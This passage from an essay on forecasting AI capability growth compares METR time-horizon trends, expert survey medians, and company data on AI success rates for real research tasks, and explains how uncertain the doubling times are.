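Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. A result that surprising is a reason to doubt both the model and the result. METR would accept any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would account for a speed-up of only 1.24 times. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae also reports METR's caveats that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle the matter because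 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) and members of the public for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians:

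| Group | Longest 80% horizon by end of 2026 | 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast, and the other two medians were only 10 to 13% higher, with more than seven months of the year left.

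The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days after 20 April. That means a doubling every 216 days, which is in effect the old seven-month trend. METR's 131-day doubling time would have given 5.8 hours. Mythos Preview is weaker evidence for the faster rate than it looks, because it came earlier than either trend predicts. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, the faster trend reaches Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in September and the slower one reaches it in December.

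Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* points out that one model above expectations isn't much of an update, because some models will always be large jumps. The post reports a larger update after Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations, as Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 already had. Repeated surprises are harder to attribute to luck, although METR's tasks and human times can still bias all the measurements in the same direction.

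The panel's longer-term forecasts are more puzzling. If experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2030, an increase of 1.2 doublings, they expected each doubling to take at least 29 months, four times the doubling time implied by their forecast for 2026. The medians may come from different people, and some experts may doubt that any model will be reliable on day-long tasks. Either way, the typical expert seems to have accepted METR's past trend without expecting it to last, and another replication of the 2019 to 2025 data would do little to change that expectation.

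### Past growth, future growth and real work

A forecast of what AI will do to jobs or research depends on three claims. The measured growth rate has to be right, it has to continue, and it has to carry over from test tasks to real work. Suppose a forecaster gives these claims probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all three hold is then 24%. If a very good replication raises the first probability to 95%, the combined probability rises to 28.5%, so the forecaster becomes only slightly more confident in the forecast.

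A trend can be measured accurately and still fail as a forecast within months. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, one group forecast how long the task horizons would be for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning first. Its median forecast was that these horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. In September 2026, the group tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and estimated a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*). That result does not mean the group had measured the earlier models badly. Progress can also turn out slower than a trend implies, and AISI states that its own exponential fit is not a prediction.

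The best evidence on real work comes from the AI companies. Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert benchmark scores into METR horizons are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every 131 days, real-work horizons are 22 months behind the benchmark.

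Whether they double that fast depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
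| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So the same data can support both sides. Growth is close to METR's when measured at 50% success, but much slower at 80%, as Naam describes. The 80% values are less reliable because they extrapolate a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of a quarter of an hour. The mix of work could also have changed. OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for running models, so the average would rise if researchers handed over more monitoring, even if the agents had not improved.

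A forecast for closing a gap of five doublings is about two years if each doubling takes five months and about eight years if each takes 19. Repeating METR's measurement can't show which doubling time is closer to correct for a job that needs 80% reliability. Finding out requires more months of data like OpenAI's, with success rates for both short and long tasks and separate figures for each kind of work.
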